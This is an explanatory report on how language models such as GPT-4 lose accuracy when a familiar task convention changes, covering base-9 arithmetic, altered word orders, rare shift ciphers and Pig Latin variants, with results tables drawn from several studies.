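# Language model failures when familiar task conventions change

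## What does it mean to change a task's conventions?

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do worse at a familiar task when one of its conventions changes. A convention is an assumption that usually goes unstated, such as that numbers are in base 10 or that the items of a Python list are counted from 0. For example, 27+62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten.

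Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, we start with the right-hand column, where 7 and 2 make one nine with nothing left over, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so we write another 0 and carry another 1, which becomes the leading digit of 100. We can check this in base 10, where the two numbers are 2×9+7 = 25 and 6×9+2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9×9, which is written as 100 in base 9.

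Someone who learned column addition as a rule could do this after a minute's explanation, if slowly, because only the point at which a column carries has changed. A person who had only memorised many base-10 sums would be stuck, or would answer 89. Researchers change conventions to test whether a language model is more like the person who learned the rule or the one who memorised sums.

### Where a model's habits come from

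A language model learns addition from examples, not from rules written into it. The model is a network of simple connected units, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strengths of the connections when the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next word. Text containing "27+62=" nearly always continues with 89, because nearly everyone writes numbers in base 10. A model could get such continuations right by learning column addition, which works in any base, or by learning something narrower that works only in base 10. Training on next-word prediction does little to favor either one.

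People then use the model through a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A prompt can state a changed convention. For example, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, told models to assume that all numbers were in base 9 and listed the nine permitted digits. A prompt can also offer help without altering the model itself. In step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps, in the simplest form by adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step." Few-shot examples are solved problems placed before the real question. One that Wu and colleagues wrote for base 11 adds 25 and 68: 5 and 8 make 12 in that base, and carrying the 1 gives 92.

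Developers train reasoning models to produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning (which strengthens outputs that earn a good score). OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. The models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2) all came before reasoning models.

### Same task, different conditions

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$. Here $f$ is the task, $x$ is the input, and $w$ is the set of conditions under which the task has a correct answer. For addition, $x$ is a pair of numbers and $w$ includes the base, so that $f_{\text{base 10}}(27, 62) = 89$ and $f_{\text{base 9}}(27, 62) = 100$. The model's own answer is whichever output $y'$ it rates most probable, given one piece of prompt that describes the task and the input and another that describes the conditions:

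$$h(f, w, x) = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{LM}}\big(y' \mid \text{prompt}_f(f, x),\ \text{prompt}_w(w)\big)$$

The test holds $f$ and $x$ fixed, changes $w$, and compares $h$ with the correct answer each time. In the addition experiment, the researchers drew a separate random sample of two-digit sums for each base, so the inputs are of the same kind but are not matched one to one. The default version of a task uses the usual conditions, and the altered version, which many papers call the counterfactual version, changes one convention. The default-altered gap is accuracy on the default version minus accuracy on the altered version. A model that got 95% of its base-10 sums and 60% of its base-9 sums right would have a gap of 35 points.

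An ordinary machine-learning test changes $x$ instead, by training the model on some questions and testing it on others. This is difficult with models trained on much of the web, because the test questions may be in the training text. Even new questions don't test whether the model can do the task under other conventions if they all follow the usual ones. A model might be able to add any two numbers, including pairs it never saw in training, but only in base 10. In slides on the work, Wu and colleagues distinguish this from memorising particular questions and call it overfitting to a task variant, meaning that what the model learned fits the usual form of the task too closely to carry over to other forms.

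A "default" convention is the one that most text follows. The altered conditions need not be unusual. Base 9 is not new, and the programming languages MATLAB and R start indexing at 1. Wu and colleagues did not try to ensure that their altered conditions were absent from pretraining, and they note that the performance gap could be larger for conditions that were absent.

In the slides, the general procedure is written as ADD<sub>base</sub>(a, b). It adds the last digits, carries if the total reaches the base, and moves one place left, with the base as a changeable setting. A model that had learned this procedure should do about equally well in base 9 and base 10, while one that had learned only ADD<sub>base-10</sub>(a, b), with the base fixed at ten, should do worse in base 9. This prediction holds only if the two versions are similarly hard, which is open to dispute even for addition because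 base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average.

The accuracy of 2023 models fell outside base 10, in some cases from near-perfect to near-zero. Most results on other tasks were less extreme, with scores under the changed conventions well below the default scores but above chance. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. A model can have an unreliable general procedure and also a very good memory for the usual case. Equal scores across bases would not prove that a model has a general procedure, because it could have learned a separate procedure for each base it met often enough. This is a real possibility for base 16, which programmers use all the time.

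### Did the model take in the change?

If a model answers 89 to the base-9 question, it may be unable to add in base 9, or it may have ignored the instruction and added correctly in base 10. To distinguish these two failures, Wu and colleagues gave each task a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the convention. The check describes the convention in the same words as the main task.

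A suitable question for base 9 is what number follows 8. The base-10 answer is 9, but base 9 has no such digit, so the next number is 10. Likewise, 78 is followed by 79 in base 10 and by 80 in base 9. For each base, the full check used the 100 smallest numbers ending in the highest digit, where finding the next number requires a carry, and 100 numbers ending in 0, where it does not. Without the second set, a model that always carried would answer every question correctly. The researchers also filtered the main sums, keeping only those whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. The sum 12+13, for example, can't show which base a model used, because the answer is 25 in both base 9 and base 10.

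The checks for other tasks follow the same pattern:

| Task | Default convention | Altered convention | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next number |
| Working out what Python code prints | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | Pick an item out of a short list or string |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Subject-verb-object order | Any of the other five orders | Put a three-word sentence back into English order |
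| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Give the starting squares of those pieces |
| Fingering guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the first three notes on each string |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Flipped or rotated | Add a line at the top, which must turn with the object |

If a model passes the check but fails the task, inattention to the instruction is unlikely to explain the failure. A failure on both is hard to interpret. The checks are also rougher than the table suggests, and Wu and colleagues admit that they relied on intuition to decide which questions were simpler. The Python check requires running a little code, so a low score may understate how well the model grasped the new rule. The addition check may overstate it, because the prompt told the model to count up through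 the preceding numbers first, and naming the next number involves adding only 1. A model could do that and still slip back into base 10 halfway through a longer sum.

### Changes that leave the convention alone

Many tests change a question without changing its conventions, and people easily confuse their results with those of tests that do change conventions. If the original question is 27+62 in base 10, asking for the same sum in base 9 changes the conventions, $w$. Asking for 28+63 changes the input, $x$, but not the rules. Asking what twenty-seven and sixty-two come to changes only the wording. This report covers changes to conventions, not to numbers, names, wording or layout.

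*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), draws much the same distinction. It groups together edits that preserve a problem's logic, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question or renaming the characters in a word problem or the variables in a program. It mentions Wu and colleagues' work on altered assumptions separately. A model that gets a problem wrong after a character is renamed is unreliable at a task it supposedly already does.

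*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models performed on average more than 20% worse on reworded versions of classic probability paradoxes than on the originals, even though the structure was the same. Some of the models' success on the classics therefore seems to depend on recognising them. But the reworded puzzles did not require models to apply an unfamiliar rule, so the decline is weak evidence about whether a model's procedure still works when conditions change.

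Some changes of convention are also shallower than they look. In one of the logic tasks, Wu and colleagues rewrote sensible premises so that they contradicted common sense. If the rewriting replaces "dogs" with "headphones", a model can reverse the substitution and solve the familiar problem without reasoning about headphones. They count changes to the number base and to list indexing as deeper. Subtracting 1 from every index does not convert the altered Python back into real Python, because dictionaries keep their ordinary keys. But a model can still solve some of these deeper variants by way of the familiar convention, just as the check on 27+62 above converted both numbers to base 10, added them and converted the total back. A right answer in base 9 is therefore good evidence that a model can handle base 9, but weaker evidence that it has a single procedure for every base.

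### Announced and unannounced changes

Wu and colleagues always tell the model what has changed, but other researchers alter a well-known problem without saying so. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected simple puzzles from the internet and had people alter a phrase or so in each. One original puzzle asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. The instructions ruled out changing only the speeds, on the grounds that models cope well with new numbers.

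An unannounced change therefore tests whether a model notices the change as well as whether it can follow the new convention. A model that answers wrongly may have taken the odd phrase for a typing error and answered the question that the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a notice that the problems were correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. Scores on the altered text problems averaged about 52 points below scores on the originals without the notice, and about 47 points below with it. Typo correction therefore explains only a little of the drop, at least for these models, none of them newer than early 2025. Unlike the announcements Wu and colleagues used, though, the notice did not tell the models what had changed.

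It can be hard to distinguish a change of conventions from a change of numbers. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) alters a famous puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the task is to decide whether all of them can end up the same colour. With those numbers they cannot. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13 they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Strictly speaking, only $x$ has changed, but the edit also breaks a looser convention that a puzzle which looks like the famous one has the famous answer. The edit makes the puzzle much easier, so extra difficulty cannot explain a failure on it.

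### The other meaning of "counterfactual"

The research also uses the word "counterfactual" in a second sense. In the study of cause and effect, a counterfactual question asks what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. For example, if a patient took a drug and recovered, would she have recovered without it? *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) uses the word this way, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) uses symbols to show why such questions are difficult. If $T$ is 1 for patients who took the drug and 0 for those who did not, we observe the outcome $Y(T)$ but never $Y(1-T)$, the outcome in the opposite case.

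The answer to 27+62 in base 9 is not unobservable in that sense, since anyone can work it out from the rules. Wu and colleagues see an informal similarity between changing $w$ and intervening in a causal model, but their tests do not require a language model to infer what would have happened to a particular patient. The label "counterfactual" can mislead even within causal research. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) objects that some existing tests use counterfactual language for problems that a model can solve without the full causal reasoning.

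## How much worse is arithmetic in an unfamiliar number base?

In 2023, GPT-4 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10, but in base 9 it got fewer than 40% of the sums right. The figures come from Wu and colleagues, who gave four models 1,000 random two-digit sums in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. The other three models were GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and the second-largest version of PaLM-2.

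Bases above ten need extra digits, so base 11 writes ten as A, and base 16 uses the letters A to F. One of the base-11 questions was 59+37. In the right-hand column, 9 plus 7 is sixteen, or one eleven and five, so we write 5 and carry 1. The next column adds up to 9, so the answer is 95. In base 10 the answer would be 96, so a model that uses base 10 for just one column gets one digit wrong and receives no credit.

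The researchers ran the sums with and without step-by-step prompting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the scores on the next-number comprehension check.

| Model | Measure | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sums, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| | Sums, without steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
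| | Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sums, step by step | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| | Sums, without steps | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| | Comprehension check | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude | Sums, step by step | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| | Sums, without steps | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| | Comprehension check | 64.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 77.5 |
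| PaLM-2 | Sums, step by step | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| | Sums, without steps | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| | Comprehension check | 51.5 | 53.5 | 100.0 | 72.0 | 93.5 |

With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored between 24 points (base 16) and 60 points (base 9) lower than in base 10. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Chance can't account for gaps this large, because with 1,000 sums per base, random variation moves a score by only about three points either way. Simply failing to understand the instruction can't account for them either, since GPT-4 missed 10% of the check questions in base 9 but 61% of the sums.

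### The weaker models

The other three models did much worse outside base 10, but their results are harder to interpret because they often failed the check as well. Half of the 200 check questions need a carry, so a model that counted in base 10 despite the instruction would get about 50% in bases 8 and 9. In base 9, Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%. On the sums themselves, a model that always added in base 10 would score zero, because every answer differs from the base-10 one. Claude scored 0.9% in base 9. Both of Claude's scores are close to what a model that always used base 10 would get, but a confused model could get similar scores.

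Wu and colleagues argue that the failed checks are themselves a sign of overfitting, since every model got 100% on the base-10 version. That seems right, because naming the number after 18 in base 9 is not hard, and a model that can count only in base 10 has learned something narrow. But a failed check doesn't show whether the model could have added in base 9 if it had understood the instruction.

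The weaker models' results are most useful where the models did well on the check. GPT-3.5 passed 96.5% of the check questions in base 8 but got 12.6% of the sums right. In base 16, PaLM-2 passed 93.5% of the check questions but got 23.4% of the sums right, or 1.2% when asked to work step by step. These gaps are larger than any of GPT-4's and are unlikely to come from the models ignoring the base.

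Asking for steps did not reliably help. It raised GPT-4's score by 15 points in base 9 and 18 points in base 11, but lowered it by 22 points in base 8. PaLM-2 got worse even in base 10, where its score fell from 98.7% to 82.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for drops like PaLM-2's. The request for steps may imply that an easy question is hard, which leads the model to overcomplicate it. Or the model may have memorised the answer without being able to derive it, so writing out a derivation introduces mistakes. The second reason would support the view that models recall sums rather than calculate them, but these scores are consistent with either reason.

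### What happens with longer numbers

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 sums with three and four digits, again with step-by-step prompting:

| Digits in each number | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell in every base as the numbers grew from two digits to four, but it fell much less in base 10. It fell by about a seventh in base 10, more than half in base 9 and nearly nine-tenths in base 16.

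Wu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of memorisation. If a model has stored the answers to base-10 sums, longer sums lower its accuracy only slightly, because it can recall the answers. In the other bases it has to calculate, and every extra digit is another chance to make a mistake. Scores in the familiar and unfamiliar bases also fell together as the sums got longer, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that some of GPT-4's skill carries over between bases.

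In base 10, there are 8,100 ways to pair two two-digit numbers, few enough that most might have appeared in a model's training data. But there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 still got 83% of its sample right, so it can't have relied on memorising whole sums at that length. It could plausibly have memorised the hundred or so single-digit sums, such as 5+8=13, and the habit of carrying at ten, as children do.

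The slow decline in base 10 is also weaker evidence than it looks, mostly because accuracy there starts so close to 100%. Suppose a model works column by column in every base and gets each column right with some fixed probability $q$. It then gets a two-digit sum right with probability $q^2$ and a four-digit sum right with probability $q^4$, so its four-digit accuracy should be the square of its two-digit accuracy. For base 9 this predicts 15%, and GPT-4 scored 14.6%. For base 10 it predicts 96%, and GPT-4 scored 83.4%. So accuracy in base 9 fell about as fast as it would for a general but error-prone procedure, while accuracy in base 10 fell faster.

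This rough calculation predicts scores that are too high for the other bases. It predicts 36% in base 8, 32% in base 11 and 55% in base 16, but the actual scores were 24%, 9% and 9%. Something more than ordinary slips must go wrong with longer numbers in those bases. GPT-4's training data may have included many two-digit numbers in base 16, because programmers write byte values that way, but far fewer sums of four-digit ones. That would be a memorisation effect, though the experiment wasn't designed to test for it.

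The calculation also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse in base 9 than in base 10. On these assumptions, it got about 99% of columns right in base 10 and about 62% in base 9, although the columns involve much the same work. Memorized base-10 digit sums would explain the difference, whether or not the model also had a general method for combining columns.

### Can a model recognise correct base-9 working?

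A model might understand base 9 and still get an answer wrong by making a mistake in the calculation. Checking someone else's working should be easier. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how well models do this in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, a wider study of models as judges, which developers use as a cheap substitute for human graders.

The judge had to pick the better of two worked solutions to a base-9 addition problem. One was correct, and the other used base-10 arithmetic but labeled each step as base 9. For 75+48, the correct solution starts with 5+8=14, since thirteen is one nine and four, and ends at 134. The incorrect solution starts with "In base-9, 5+8=13" and ends at 123. A judge that can add in base 9 could decide from the first line. For comparison, the judge also evaluated the same sums in base 10, where the base-10 solution is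 correct.

They tried five ways of prompting GPT-4 to judge, all of which included some general rules for grading. Guessing would score 50%.

| What GPT-4 did before its verdict | Base 9 (%) | Base 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3 | 63.9 |
| Wrote out its reasoning | 22.2 | 84.3 |
| Judged the pair in both orders and settled any conflict | 20.4 | 82.4 |
| The same, with reasoning when settling the conflict | 22.2 | 87.0 |
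| Wrote its own grading criteria and its own solution | 93.5 | 94.4 |

With the first four methods, GPT-4 scored far below chance in base 9, choosing the base-10 working about four times in five. In the original experiment, a low score could come from any kind of error, but here the judge erred towards the familiar convention, even though the prompt stated the base and the judge had to add at most a single column.

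The size of the gap is less trustworthy than its direction. Zeng and colleagues chose sums that GPT-4 had got wrong when the prompt contained four solved examples or fewer, and right when it contained sixteen. This was reasonable, because a model that can already solve a problem will easily recognise the solution. But choosing sums that were hard in base 9, without also requiring them to be hard in base 10, exaggerates the difference. The set was also small, since the percentages fit a total of only 54 sums.

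The last row of the table is surprising because GPT-4 had failed these sums without many solved examples, yet it judged solutions in base 9 almost as well as in base 10 once it had drafted its own solution and some criteria. The draft may not need to be right, since even a few correct base-9 digit sums would contradict those in the impostor solution. If so, GPT-4 could already do some base-9 arithmetic but did not use it when it only compared the two solutions.

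Weaker judges mostly gave no usable result. When asked only for a verdict, ChatGPT and Falcon, an open model, scored almost exactly 50% in both bases because they nearly always picked the solution in the same position, whatever it contained. With the strongest method, PaLM-2 scored 92.6% in base 10 but 52.8% in base 9, so the method that greatly helped GPT-4 did very little for PaLM-2 in the unfamiliar base. Llama 2 scored higher in base 9 (65.7%) than in base 10 (48.1%), which is hard to explain except as noise in a small test.

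### Number puzzles in fifteen bases

There is evidence from a different kind of task that an unusual base need not lower a model's accuracy. Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, gave models short puzzles in which unknown symbols stand for digits. In one base-10 puzzle, A B is 51, A C is 57 and D B is 41, and the model must find D C. A must be 5, C must be 7 and D must be 4, so the answer is 47.

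To change the base, they combined the symbols in another base but still wrote the values on the right in base 10. In base 9, for example, the same symbols would make A B equal to 5×9+1 = 46, A C equal to 52 and D B equal to 37, so D C would be 43. They tried every base from 4 to 19 except 10. Each puzzle came in two versions, one with the letters A to D and one with random strings instead.

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solved all 30 puzzles. GPT-4 solved 28, missing bases 12 and 16 in the version with letters. Both bases ordinarily use A and B as digits, which may have caused the errors, but GPT-4 solved the puzzles in bases 13 to 15, which ordinarily use them too. GPT-3.5 solved 14, with no obvious pattern.

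It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-4o can add in base 9. Wu and colleagues stated the base and asked for a sum in it, with an answer in the same base. In the puzzles, nobody tells the model the base, the given values and the answer are all in base 10, and no column ever needs a carry. The puzzles may not even require the model to work out the base. In the example above, replacing B with C adds 6, whether the symbol in front is A or D, so D C must be 6 more than D B. The same subtraction gives the right answer in any base:

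$$DC = DB + (AC - AB)$$

A model could solve every puzzle of this form using base-10 arithmetic, without recognizing that the base had changed. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that the newer models have a general procedure for working in different bases, though they do show that the unfamiliar relation between symbols and values didn't cause these models to make errors.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also used ten harder puzzles adapted from linguistics competitions, about real languages that count in bases such as 5, 6, 8 and 20. Here the operations mattered more than the base. Spoken numbers usually leave their arithmetic unmarked, as when English says "twenty-three" for 20+3. o1-mini could not consistently solve puzzles that left the operations unmarked in this way, but it scored at the ceiling when the researchers wrote in the plus and multiplication signs. With the signs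 added, a puzzle based on Drehu, a South Pacific language that counts in twenties, became a set of equations such as (masaad × pagig) + masaad + opbob = 31, where "pagig" stands for 20. o1-mini was good at algebra, and in these equations the base is another unknown to solve for.

### Plain addition in newer models

Newer models still make mistakes in base 10 if the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, to add pairs of random numbers. The numbers had from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length, and the prompt included the instruction "Write just the answer." Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code stayed accurate on long numbers, and it usually did the addition with a short Python program. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below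 100% as the numbers grew, and most models were already making a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

Most of the errors were misalignments or close carries. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways, for example by treating 555555+123456 as if the first number were 5555550. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column comes to 9, or fails to carry when it comes to 10. It might answer 39 to 10+19, or 20 to 11+19. The two kinds made up 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. Claude's were mostly close carries, and the other two models' were mostly misalignments.

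Some of the misalignment seems to come from how the software splits text before the model processes it, which has little to do with whether the model knows how to add. GPT-5 receives long numbers in chunks of three digits, with one or two digits left over at the end unless the length is divisible by three. It was more accurate when no digits were left over.

The close carries are more direct evidence of what the model has learned. Bie and colleagues found that errors on them are roughly independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it should get all $n$ close carries in a sum right with probability $(1-p)^n$. Even a 1% error rate would make about one sum in seven wrong when there are 15 close carries, which is typical of 75-digit numbers. The researchers checked where the first mistake fell in sums with exactly 15 close carries, and for several models the pattern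 matched this prediction quite well. In this account, as in the column-by-column calculation for GPT-4 above, the model has something like a procedure but does not carry it out reliably.

In column addition as taught in school, a total of 9 never carries and a total of 10 always does, so totals near that boundary are no harder than others. Errors that cluster there suggest that the models partly estimate whether a column carries. Writing only the answer probably makes this worse, because the model has to produce the leftmost digit before it has written any of the columns to the right, whereas a person adds from right to left and knows each carry before needing it. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, found none that did significantly better, and concluded that current models have not learned a reliable way to add.

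Base 10 is therefore an imperfect baseline for measuring the effect of changed conventions. A model that fails in base 9 may lack a reliable general procedure in both bases, but practice in base 10 lets it answer correctly there until the numbers get long.

Bie and colleagues tested only base 10, and none of the later studies described here repeats the sums of Wu and colleagues on a frontier model from 2026, so the current size of the gap between base 10 and base 9 is unknown. Two-digit sums may now be too easy to reveal a gap. A model could score close to 100% on them in both bases and still do much worse in base 9 than in base 10 on 20-digit sums, a length at which most of the 2025 models made mistakes even in base 10.

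## What happens when word order, the alphabet or a cipher is unusual?

English normally puts the subject before the verb and the object after it, as in "the dog chased the cat". Wu and colleagues tested whether models could still identify a sentence's main subject and main verb when that order changed. They used 100 sentences, each presented in normal English and in five invented versions of English, one for each of the other possible orders. In verb-subject-object order, the example becomes "chased the dog the cat". In object-verb-subject order, it becomes "the cat chased the dog", which looks like normal English but means that the dog did the chasing. A model that reads this sentence in normal English order will name the cat as the subject.

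Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 88% with normal word order and between 63% and 68% with the five other orders. Random variation can move a score on 100 sentences by up to about ten points, so the drop is probably real, but the small differences among the five unusual orders may not be. Claude showed no consistent drop.

GPT-4's gap of 20 to 25 points is much smaller than its 77-point gap between base 10 and base 9 without steps. One likely reason is that sentences contain clues that don't depend on word order. "Chased" is recognizable as a verb in any position, and a model can often infer from the meaning who did what. In base-9 addition, the stated rule is the only clue to the right answer. The altered word orders also exist in other languages (Japanese puts the verb last and Irish puts it first), so training data includes them, though not with English words.

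### Predicting failures from the training objective

Reordered English and base 9 are both rarer in training text than their default versions. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain model failures mainly by this rarity. Autoregression means next-word prediction, the task of pretraining. They argue that a system built for one job and then used for another will keep traces of the first. They compare this to the human spine, which evolved for life on four legs and gives many of us back pain now that we walk on two.

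They derived three predictions from this. Models should do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally complex rare ones, because they have had more practice. They should do better when the correct answer is probable text. The probability of the input should also matter, but less. All three predictions should hold even for tasks with a single right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

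The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. If only one output could have produced the input, the first factor is zero for every other candidate and the second makes no difference. But a model's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so a common phrase can score higher than the right answer.

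Suppose a model has to decode a sentence that ends in the unlikely phrase "a bridge of their owl". It might treat the coded text as nine times more likely to have come from "owl" than from "own". If "own" is a thousand times more likely to end that sentence, the model will still favor "own" by more than a hundred to one. These ratios are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models calculated the two factors separately, not that they actually do.

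### Twenty-five versions of one cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. Rot-13, short for "rotate by 13", moves each letter 13 places, so "Stay" becomes "Fgnl". Rot-2 moves each letter two places, so "Stay" becomes "Uvca". To decode either, we move each letter back by the same number of places.

The 25 possible shifts use the same procedure with one setting changed, much like addition in different bases, but people use some shifts far more often than others. Members of online forums write spoilers and puzzle hints in rot-13 so that nobody reads them by accident. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and tutorials often begin with a shift of 1. McCoy and colleagues found that these three shifts were the most common in a large collection of web text, where rot-13 was about 60 times as common as rot-2.

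In one test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to decode the same 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, encoded with every alphabet shift from 1 (rot-1) to 25 (rot-25). The prompt named the shift and showed one sentence with its coded form, but did not ask for intermediate steps. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and about half in rot-13. It scored below 3% on all 22 other shifts, including 2% on rot-2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% on rot-13 and zero on every other shift.

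Difficulty doesn't easily explain the failure on rot-2. If small shifts are easier because they need less counting, rot-2 should score between rot-1 and rot-3, and if all shifts are equally complex, the scores should be equal. The answers were the same sentences for every cipher, so they were no less probable for the rare ones. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between base 9 and base 10, where the base-9 sums have slightly more digits. Frequency doesn't explain everything, though, because GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, which was by far the most common shift in the web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained more tutorials and fewer forum posts than that text.

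The wrong answers differed in kind as well as number. On rot-13, GPT-4's output was on average 3.4 single-letter edits away from the right sentence, so a typical error was a wrong word or two. On rot-10 the average was 68.4 edits, and GPT-4 often produced fluent sentences unrelated to the input, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech and a version of the sentence about the quick brown fox. On rot-2 it sometimes decoded ordinary sentences into talk of decryption and code breakers, apparently because the instructions mentioned a cipher. These errors were closer to guesses at what a decoded message might say than to the wrong letters a person would produce if they understood the cipher but lost count.

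### Other rare variants

McCoy and colleagues made similar comparisons with other simple tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Common variant | Score (%) | Rare variant | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | Add "-ay" | 39 | Add "-uv" | 13 |
| Form an acronym | Use first letters | 76 | Use second letters | 3 |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0 |
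| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse alphabetical order | 32 |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "-ay", so "long" becomes "onglay". The researchers invented the version that adds "-uv". The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so a model could answer some of those questions by remembering pairs of temperatures from weather reports or recipes. The researchers chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers, to check whether the Fahrenheit answers were just more familiar numbers. On these inputs, GPT-4 scored 44% with the common formula and 0% with the other.

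Some of these rare variants may also be harder. Finding the second letter of a word takes more work than finding the first, particularly for a model that processes text in chunks of several letters. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of single-chunk words when asked, so it had the information, but this doesn't show that it could use the information within a longer task. Sorting has a better control, because people mention ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often, whereas reverse alphabetical order is about 150 times rarer than alphabetical order in the web text. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so working backwards is not a problem in itself.

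Pig Latin also has real variants that differ only in what they add to words beginning with a vowel. "In" can become "inway", "inay", "inyay" or "inhay". GPT-4 was less accurate at writing the rarer variants, scoring 42% with the most common ending and 23% with a rare one. When told to use an unusual ending, it sometimes wrote the familiar "inay" instead, much as the GPT-4 judges described above preferred base-10 working in base-9 sums.

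Pig Latin has no single default version, and neither do formulas for multiplying and adding. McCoy and colleagues therefore see the gap between default and altered tasks as one case of a broader effect, in which a model is more accurate on variants it has seen more often. If they are right, "default" and "altered" are just convenient categories, and some altered versions should be much easier than others. GPT-4's performance fits this view, since it scored higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11.

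### Improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues tested how the answer itself affects accuracy by keeping the task fixed and making the sentences stranger. They changed "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" to "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then to a shuffled version of the same words. Between the ordinary and shuffled sentences, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% to 13% at decoding rot-13, from 97% to 53% at reversing a list of words, and from 83% to 2% at swapping every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it.

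None of this involves changing a convention, but it makes tests that do harder to interpret, because an unusual rule often produces an unusual answer. For example, 27+62=100 is far less probable as text than 27+62=89, even in a prompt about base 9. The gap between a model's scores on the default and altered versions of a task can therefore reflect both a poorly learned procedure and a pull towards familiar answers, and the total score doesn't separate the two.

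### What happens when GPT-4 writes out its steps

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for immediate answers because they wanted to compare tasks rather than find the best possible scores. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested shift ciphers again with step-by-step prompting in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They used single seven-letter strings instead of sentences, ranging from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The main prompt included a solved example that decoded "fgnl" one letter at a time.

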